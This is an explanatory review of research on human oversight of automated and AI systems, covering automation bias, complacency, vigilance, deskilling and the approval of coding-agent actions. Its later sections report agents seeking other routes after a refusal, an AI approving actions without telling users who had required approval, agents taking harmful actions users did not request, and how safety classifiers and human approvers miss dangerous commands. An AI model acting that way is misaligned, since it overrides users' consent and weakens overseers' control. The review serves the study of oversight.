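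In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan took part in a randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o that they could consult or ignore. For half the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted the chatbot.

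Physicians who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those who received flawed ones on three of the six cases, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. The study had no group working without a chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from harm done by the errors and how much from help given by the correct answers.

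### Why dermatologists barely listened

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) found almost the opposite. In the study, 223 dermatologists classified 24 sets of skin lesion images as benign or malignant. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their minds. They switched in only 10% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right (139 of 1,384), and gave up their answer in 14% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong (82 of 569).

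After seeing the AI's advice, the dermatologists changed 139 wrong answers to right ones and 82 right answers to wrong ones. The net gain of 57 in more than 5,000 classifications matches the 1% improvement that the researchers report. The dermatologists relied only very slightly more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, and they mostly kept their own answers, so the gain is weak evidence that they judged the advice well.

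The gap between the dermatologists and the radiologists is partly due to how the studies counted errors. Dratsch and colleagues counted every wrong final answer, while Küper and colleagues counted only right answers that a dermatologist abandoned, so the dermatologists' 14% is bound to look better than the radiologists' 80% and 54%.

Another difference is that the dermatologists had decided before they saw any advice, and people who are confident in a decision change it less readily. With 15 years of experience on average, they could also check an AI's verdict by looking at the lesion again, whereas a physician with a written case has to work through the whole diagnosis to check a chatbot's answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), links automation bias to this difficulty, with people deferring more to an AI when its output is harder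 to check independently.

Expertise can also make people defer too little to machines. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that about 75% of studies on algorithm aversion find it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts such as physicians. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, only slightly above the 74% scored by those without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

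The experiments also planted errors far more often than a useful product would make them. Three in ten of the later suggestions to the radiologists were wrong, as were half of those to the physicians in the flawed-advice group. It's hard to say which way this biases the results, because people may learn to distrust a tool that fails so often, or may not have time to learn this. If a tool were nearly always right, people would probably defer to it more on the rare occasions when it was wrong.

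Real tools do well overall. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomized about 106,000 women. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with 44% less reading work and no increase in cancers that surfaced between screening rounds. This is consistent with the findings of Dratsch and colleagues because, as in the flight simulator, an aid can improve overall results while making people worse on the cases it gets wrong.

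### Doubting the advice and taking it anyway

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested whether overseers who feel uneasy about a recommendation reject it. In this pilot study, 59 nurses and 9 physicians each read 21 short patient cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI, 10 of them right and 11 deliberately wrong. They accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it had been right. They gained ten points for each good decision and lost ten for each bad one.

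Participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the correct ones on a seven-point scale, yet they accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748). The first wrong recommendation came fifth. In one of the two series of cases, average trust fell from 5.38 for the fourth recommendation to 3.56 for the fifth, but 16 of 34 people still accepted the fifth. Because the trust figures are averages, they don't show whether the people who accepted a wrong recommendation also doubted it. The sample was also small, and the participants came from a paid online panel.

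The participants rejected 50% of the wrong recommendations and 16% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.97. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, and their decisions were right 66% of the time, compared with 48% if they had accepted every recommendation.

They did lean towards accepting the advice, but this reduced their accuracy only slightly. With the same ability to tell right advice from wrong, a neutral threshold would have brought their accuracy to about 69%. To reject 80% of the wrong advice, they would also have had to reject about 45% of the right advice.

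### Why people take the machine's word

The best-supported explanation is that people accept the machine's answer to save effort. Skitka set up the written emergencies partly to find out whether people who make commission errors see the contradicting evidence and discount it, or never look. The bias disappeared once the evidence was in plain view, so Skitka concluded that people mostly don't look. The eye-tracking results support this, but later laboratory work suggests that some people look at the contradicting reading and still fail to take it in.

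People also hand over responsibility to the machine. In the flight simulator, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.66 for commission errors. They gave these answers after the session, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

Perceived authority has weaker support as an explanation. Aviation Today suggests that people obey computers as they obey authority figures, partly because they believe computers are smarter than they are. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency. But the simulator students underestimated their aid's accuracy. They guessed that its prompts were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, and they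 still followed its wrong prompts.

Some commission errors may come from an urge to act rather than from trust in computers. In the car and reactor scenarios, people favoured whichever source recommended doing something. They sided with the computer when it recommended shutting down the reactor, and about as strongly with the gauges when those indicated a shutdown. Wrong prompts in the flight simulator usually called for action too, so the same urge would have produced some of the errors there. It would explain why people follow false alarms, but not why they believe a machine that wrongly reports that all is well.

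Chatbots' fluent language may make their wrong answers easier to accept. An older aid flashed a message, whereas a chatbot supplies paragraphs of plausible reasoning, which NEJM Clinician calls a "fluency trap." Liu and colleagues add that language models express high confidence whether or not they are right. This is plausible, but none of the trials above varied how fluent the advice was, so the size of the effect is unknown.

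In February 2026 two academics at the Wharton business school named the extreme case "cognitive surrender." The Straits Times quotes their definition, in which a person "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own." Automation bias in the original sense involves a prompt that conflicts with a gauge, and a person who resolves the conflict badly or fails to notice it. A person who has surrendered has no view of their own that could conflict with the AI's answer.

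Liu and colleagues similarly distinguish cognitive offloading, in which people use a machine to retrieve facts or do routine paperwork, from cognitive outsourcing, in which they leave the reasoning itself to the machine. Skitka's students, who relied on the aid to do their monitoring, were already partway to surrender. Chatbots can now take over the judging as well, and an overseer who lets them do so no longer makes the judgment that oversight exists to provide.

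### What reduces it

Telling people to check an automated aid does little to stop them from following its wrong prompts. In a follow-up with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs, Skitka compared three kinds of training. Students who were told only that they *could* check the aid's prompts followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong ones. Those who were told that they *must* check did little better, at 3.31. A third group was taught about automation bias, including both kinds of error and how to avoid them, and followed 2.59. Adding the word "Verify" to each prompt made no difference, and neither did having a second crew member.

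Nothing in that study reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 of six, perhaps because a missing prompt, unlike a wrong one, gives even a well-trained person no occasion to check. The Pakistani physicians' 20-hour course did not prevent automation bias either, though without an untrained group for comparison, we can't tell how much worse they would have done without it.

The evidence that accountability reduces people's errors with automation is mixed. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers made pilots accountable for their performance, the pilots' errors did not fall significantly. Pilots who reported that they *felt* accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. Feeling responsible may have made them more careful, or they may have felt responsible because they were already careful. Organisations shouldn't expect that putting a name on each approval will reduce errors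 much on its own.

A cognitive forcing measure makes people think before they can rely on advice, usually by requiring them to commit to an answer first. Liu and colleagues describe such a scheme for supervising medical trainees, who must state their own reasoning before they review the AI's. The dermatologists worked in this order and kept 86% of their right answers when the AI was wrong. But they also kept 90% of their wrong answers when the AI was right, so answering first may also lead people to reject a lot of good advice.

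Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's does not always prevent automation bias. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 94 radiographers and students judged X-rays before they saw the output of an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. The AI's feedback did not help when it was wrong. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so neither measures the effect of the order.

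Rainey and colleagues also tested explanations in the form of heatmaps, which showed the areas of the X-ray that had most influenced the AI's verdict. These were meant to let radiographers see when the AI had relied on the wrong part of the image. Accuracy improved when the AI was right, as it also did when participants saw only a diagnosis and a percentage confidence, but it did not improve when the AI was wrong. This fits the hotel-review experiments, in which explanations mostly made people more willing to accept advice regardless of its quality. Liu and colleagues likewise report that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes raise trust in wrong recommendations. Because an explanation comes from the same system that made the error, it helps only people who know enough to find fault with it.

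The most encouraging result comes from giving people a second assessment of the AI's advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional help from ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a numerical rating and a traffic light that averaged the assessments of three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

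The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot separate their effects. The light seems more likely to have mattered, because the benchmark figure was the same for every case. But physicians could also defer to the light. If the three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light would be green, and a physician who had come to rely on it would have even less reason to check the answer.

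## Complacency: watching for failures that rarely come

The pilots who shut down a healthy engine were following an alert, but overseers can also fail without any bad advice, because they have stopped looking. Complacency means checking a dependable system less than the risk warrants. It overlaps with automation bias, since Skitka concluded that people who follow wrong prompts mostly haven't looked at the gauges. But a complacent overseer can also miss a fault on which the machine gave no answer, whereas automation bias involves favouring an answer it gave.

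People get worse at detecting signals over the course of a watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. It doesn't depend on trust, and it occurs even when people watch a dial with no machine to help them.

### Long watches and rare targets

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force suspected that its radar operators grew less alert during a shift, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth designed a test to find out. In his clock test, published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer step around a blank dial and responded whenever it made a double jump. Their accuracy dropped by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. In a later air traffic control simulation, 52 people watched 16 targets for two hours, with ten changes to spot every half hour, and took longer to respond as the session went on.

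The 10% drop is modest, but those air traffic watchers had a signal every three minutes on average, while the overseer of a good AI system may wait days for one.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. This is called the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent photographs. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did. When tools were rare, they also decided much faster that a display didn't contain one.

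Other researchers suspected that people were just pressing the "absent" key too quickly, and found that observers who could correct their last response caught their mistakes. But in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, letting people correct their answers did not remove the effect.

A phone game about airport screening produced a steeper drop. Players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found these 27% of the time, against 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, points out that cancer is present in perhaps one routine mammogram in a hundred, but any particular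 sign of it can be ten times rarer. Faults in AI output probably follow the same pattern, so an overseer may see some fault every day but a given kind of fault only once a year.

Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that low prevalence typically reduces false alarms as well as hits, which suggests a stricter threshold and a shorter search. The stricter threshold is partly sensible. If p is again the share of faulty cases, B the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, an ideal observer flags a case only if what they see is more likely under "fault" than under "no fault" by a factor of at least

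(1 − p) ÷ p × B ÷ M

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the factor is 1 when half of the cases are faulty and 99 when one in a hundred is. So as faults get rarer, an observer who wants only to be right as often as possible should require much stronger evidence before reporting one. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the factor is 1 when one in a hundred cases is faulty, and requiring stronger evidence is a mistake. A shorter search is harder to defend in either case, because the observer gives up before seeing the evidence.

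### Steady machines and divided attention

Complacency in the strict sense involves a machine that does the monitoring. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested for it with 24 adults on a simple flight simulation. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks, while software monitored four gauges and reset them when they drifted out of range. Sixteen gauge faults occurred in every ten-minute block, and participants had to catch any the software missed.

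Half of the participants used software with constant reliability. For some of them it caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block, and for the others it caught 9. For the remaining participants it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. The researchers had warned everyone that the software was not completely reliable. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but from the second block on, people with the varying software caught more of its failures. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate in the constant group stayed low. When the software stopped working altogether in the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did not reach the other group's level.

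It made no significant difference whether the constant software caught 14 faults or 9. The groups with constant and changing software had the same number of failures to catch on average, so the rarity of failures can't explain the result. The researchers had predicted it from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it and stop revising that view if nothing changes. Software whose reliability kept changing gave people a reason to keep checking it.

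Software that misses two faults in 16 is bad by the standards of current products, and the experiment can't show what happens when software catches 99.9% of faults. The researchers suspected that complacency would still limit performance at that level.

Complacency may also occur only when people have other tasks to do. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people. When people also had to do the joystick and fuel tasks, those whose software had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference.

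On this evidence, complacency is a way of dividing attention, so giving overseers nothing else to do should reduce it, but this would help less than the experiment suggests. Participants worked in half-hour sessions and, if the faults followed the 1992 schedule, had at least two failures to catch every ten minutes. Mackworth's watchers also had a single task and still got worse at it within half an hour. An overseer whose only job is to watch an agent that goes wrong once a month avoids complacency but has a vigilance problem instead, and people who answer an agent's permission requests all day may well have both.

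### What a check is worth

People may also stop looking because looking isn't worth it. Let c be the cost of a check, p the probability that the output has a fault, d the probability that the check finds the fault, and b the benefit of finding it. Checking pays only when

p × d × b ≥ c

Suppose, with invented figures, that a check takes $5 worth of a reviewer's time, finds 80% of faults, and saves $10,000 for each fault it finds.

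| Outputs with a fault | Expected benefit of a check | Smallest saving that justifies a $5 check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $80 | $625 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.80 | $62,500 |

When failures occur 1 time in 100, the check saves 16 times what it costs, but at 1 in 10,000 it loses an average of $4.20 per check. The true drop in value is probably larger, because people also catch a smaller share of failures when failures are rarer (the prevalence effect).

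A reviewer who rarely checks a very reliable system may be doing the right thing, and in that case is by definition not complacent. To show complacency, a researcher has to show that someone checks less often than the best policy would require. In the simulator experiment, the group with varying software caught far more failures than the constant group and did no worse on the joystick and fuel tasks, so the constant group could have checked more often without doing measurably worse on those tasks. Without this result, checking rarely might have looked like the best policy, because the researchers told participants to focus on those two tasks and a fault that nobody noticed corrected itself after ten seconds.

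The objection also assumes that the reviewer knows the fault rate, p. If one output in 100 is faulty, a run of 300 clean ones still happens about 5% of the time. In general, n clean outputs in a row rule out only fault rates above roughly 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95% level. Supporting a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean outputs, and only works if the reviewer would have spotted every fault and the system hasn't changed. Most people relax long before that, and once they stop checking, they also stop learning what p is.

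The benefit b also depends on who receives it. A company may save $10,000 when a reviewer finds a fault, while the reviewer gets perhaps $100 worth of credit and goodwill. If 1 in 100 items has a fault, each check is then worth 80 cents to the reviewer and costs $5.

### Paying people to look

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study operations at the Wharton business school, modelled this mismatch as a contract between a company and a worker who oversees AI. In their model, the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as the AI gets more reliable, which Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* calls a "human-AI contracting paradox". *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of sustaining any effort at all grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

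A simplified version with the figures above shows the mechanism. The company can't see whether the reviewer checked, only whether the final output was right, so it pays a bonus w for each right output. Checking raises the chance of a right output by p × d. The reviewer will therefore check only if w × p × d is at least c, which means that

w ≥ c ÷ (p × d)

The bonus has to be at least $625 when one output in 100 is faulty, and at least $62,500 when one in 10,000 is. The company pays it on nearly every output, because nearly every output is right whether or not anyone checks it.

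Under this contract, a more reliable AI can be too expensive to check. Suppose that a fault costs the company $10 million. If the fault rate is 1 in 10,000, a check is worth $800 to the company and takes $5 of work, so it is worth doing. But the company would have to pay $62,500 for it, so it doesn't buy the check. If the fault rate is 1 in 100, the same check is worth $80,000 and costs about $625, so the company buys it.

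The cost of getting reviewers to check depends heavily on what the company can observe and enforce. It could instead fine a reviewer $62,500 for letting a fault through. The threat would cost the company little, but few employees could pay the fine. It could pay only for faults found, at an expected cost of $5 a check, but a reviewer who reads 50 outputs a day would find about one fault in a working year and would have a strong motive to report faults that aren't there. Planting test faults changes these costs, because the company can then score reviewers on how many they catch.

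According to Wharton, a rational company may instead delay adopting better AI, let the AI run alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a related model by Guan and colleagues, in which the machine that is most accurate on its own may also not give the best overall results. Bastani and Cachon's more practical advice is to prefer systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that reviewers know where to look.

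These results describe idealised workers, and none of these papers measured how real reviewers' effort changed as an AI improved. Many people check work carefully because they take pride in it or fear the harm a mistake could do. On the other hand, the model assumes that people can pay attention at will for enough money, and Mackworth's results suggest that part of the decline in attention isn't a choice.

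### Bainbridge's ironies

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described most of these problems in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about chemical plants, power stations and cockpits.

1. Designers see the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, which are mainly to monitor the system and to take over when it fails.
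2. Taking over requires skill, and skills decay without use. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one.
3. Operators take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual at the moment when they have less.
4. Monitoring fails as well, because nobody can attend for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks.
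5. The company installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, who therefore can't check its decisions as they happen. The operator can judge only whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task."
6. The most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may therefore need the most spending on human training.

Mackworth's data don't fully support the fourth step. His watchers became somewhat less accurate within half an hour, but they still detected signals. The fifth step is the strongest for AI, though it applies fully only where the overseer would have to redo the reasoning.

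Bainbridge also anticipated that some remedies would fail. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Causing artificial failures to keep operators alert would make them distrust the system, which can also do harm. In a 1980 study Bainbridge cites, a computer aid made results worse because operators kept making the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in each shift or, if that is impossible, practice on a simulator. Some operators apparently arranged their own practice. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, they switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

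### Losing the thread and losing the skill

An overseer who isn't operating a system can, within minutes, lose situation awareness, the grasp of what the system is doing now and what it will do next. Bainbridge observed that manual operators arrived in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't get that time. Accounts of this problem often cite the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the crew had to fly the aircraft by hand. A programmer whose coding agent gets stuck after two hours of unsupervised work faces a milder version of the same problem.

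Skill should fade more slowly. The best-measured case is in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

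Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days without it, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648). This drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. On days with the AI, the figure was 25.3%. Comparing only the days with and without the AI after it arrived would have suggested that it improved detection, although the doctors had done at least as well before they had it.

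The comparison wasn't randomised. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who thinks the extra workload may be to blame for the fall in detection. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, a pattern that chance alone tends to produce. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient did not change.

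Even if the AI caused the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time did not distort their results, because doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in skill over a few months. That is also a good argument against their main claim, that the doctors lost skill. They also suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using such an AI. This sounds like complacency that carried over into the days when the AI was off.

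A Norwegian trial supports that reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a rougher measure than confirmed adenomas.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
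|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, because the Norwegians had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days when the researchers tested them. The experienced Norwegians are a weak test, though, because the AI never improved their results, so they may never have relied on it. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few procedures in the last phase, one of them only 14.

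Sánchez's October 2026 review found direct evidence of medical deskilling only in the Polish study. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* nonetheless extends the concern to all expert work, using the hypothetical example of a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years and becomes worse at noticing missing clauses. It proposes regular practice without the AI, as Bainbridge did.

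Bainbridge also worried that the first people to monitor an automated plant, who had once run it by hand, were relying on skills that their successors would never acquire. Neither colonoscopy study could test this. All of the Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began.

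## Approving the actions of AI agents

Most of the evidence on how people oversee AI agents comes from programmers, because they were the first large group to do it every day. They usually oversee agents while doing other work, and people in the simulator experiments became complacent under the same condition.

### How an agent asks permission

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent reads some files, edits one, and then needs to run a command. The software around the AI model shows the programmer the command and waits for a decision. The programmer can usually allow the command once, refuse it, or allow all commands of that kind from then on. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents will look for another way to reach the goal after a refusal.

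AI agents differ in how much they ask users to approve. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's agent mode gave users no way to approve or deny what it did in its remote browser. In Anthropic's Claude, a second AI model sometimes approved an action, such as creating an email draft, even when the user had chosen the setting "Needs approval". Claude did not tell the user this, so the user could reasonably have believed that it did nothing without their consent.

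Most approval prompts in commercial products also show the overseer only a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that runs a set-up script. The command looks routine, but approving it means approving all the code in the script, which the prompt doesn't show.

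Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many routine requests for permission. Mackworth's watchers also lost attention over a session, but little happened on the dial they watched, whereas a tired approver is busy the whole time and has given the same answer dozens of times.

*Looks Fine to Me* distinguishes three kinds of oversight. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully people think they have checked. *Behavioural oversight* is what an observer can see them do, such as reading code or running tests. *Effective oversight* is whether they found the fault and fixed it. Clicking "approve" is behavioural oversight, and a company's records may contain thousands of approvals without any effective oversight.

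### One dangerous command among routine ones

The largest test of effective oversight at the permission prompt comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports the results. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They approved or refused the agent's requests while working in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command had no effect.

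The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also ran the same commands past its classifier, an AI model that reviews an agent's actions and blocks those it judges harmful or unauthorised. It blocked 89% of them. The published totals fix all four combinations:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
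| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's refusal rate did not change with session length.

With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. A bigger concern is that the testers may not have behaved as programmers do at work. They had no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved in a test environment could do harm. For those testers, approving was not a mistake. A programmer whose own database is at stake would probably check more carefully before approving.

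Other features of the test made the job easier than real work. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people careful. The command was clearly dangerous, while many harmful actions by real agents look like sensible steps towards the user's goal. Every session also contained a dangerous command, so such commands were far more common than in ordinary use.

The drop from 17% to 5% is harder to attribute to the setting, since the testers had as little to lose at the first prompt as at the fiftieth. But people who click quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who saw the command late may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic does not report how the vendor decided when to show the command, or how many testers saw it late.

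Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, or how many the classifier blocked in the same sessions, so the test gives no false-alarm rate for either side. The nearest substitute is in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an earlier version of the classifier. That version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' real work. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic concedes that for someone who reviews every action carefully, handing the job to the classifier is "arguably a regression".

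Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because the article announced that the classifier would become the default for most individual and team subscribers a week later. The article also reported that, among real sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety system, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't asked for. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an independent programmer, accepts that the classifier is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants independent confirmation of the company's claims about the classifier's resistance to deliberate attacks.

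### What people do with real prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click by reflex, but an approval rate alone can't distinguish people who never read the prompts from effective overseers. The overseer from the first section, who caught 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flagged 2% of sound ones, would approve about 98% of all actions because so few are harmful.

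Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and most of those rules were so broad that they approved practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off. Users in those sessions answered no permission prompts, so the 97% covers only the requests that still reached a person.

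The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Each plan appears once, in plain language, and users know better than anyone whether it matches what they want. They may well reject most of these plans because they prefer a different approach, so the figure shows that they read plans but is only weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous one.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

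That is plausible, but the higher interruption rate has other possible explanations. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. People most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Those are mostly complaints about progress, so even if users are supervising the work better, they are not necessarily better protected against harm.

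People object to finished work far more often than to work in progress. In the real Claude Code sessions collected in *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but sent a correction or complaint after about 46% of their prompts. Objecting afterwards is fine for a badly written function, which the agent can rewrite, but too late for a deleted file.

Developers who carefully review an AI agent's code don't always review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Code review can't make up for this, because an agent that reads a secret file or deletes data may leave no trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents approved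 actions without a close look more often than those who did not. Perhaps the heaviest users hear about more incidents and also see more approval prompts and tire of them, but a survey at a single point in time can't show whether that is the reason.

Habitual approval is also a poor measure of trust. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* may have kept approving out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a company would be wrong to treat their approvals as a sign of growing confidence in the agent and loosen its controls.

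### Feeling careful and catching the fault

Besides answering permission prompts, people who oversee agents may have to decide whether to accept finished work. *Looks Fine to Me*, published in October 2026, tested this with 36 participants, who each used a coding agent on six small programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a defect that the checks missed. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. In one task, for example, the code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would have exposed this, because the balance should then be zero.

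Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. When they missed it, they still rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. The researchers traced where the checking failed:

| What participants did | Tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk that came from the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
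| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The biggest drop came early, between doing some check and doing a relevant one. Participants often reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own code. If any check counts as oversight, 92% of the tasks received it.

Participants who caught a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it, though part of the difference must be the time it took to repair the code. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

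Seeing the agent fail made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is only a hint. It fits the older finding that people check less when a system performs steadily.

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 described similar habits at work. Besides relying on plans and passing tests, they skimmed the agent's summaries for anything odd, and they trusted the agent most in areas they knew least about. One had shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and said "they looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when the answers matched, which helps only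 if the two agents don't make the same mistakes.

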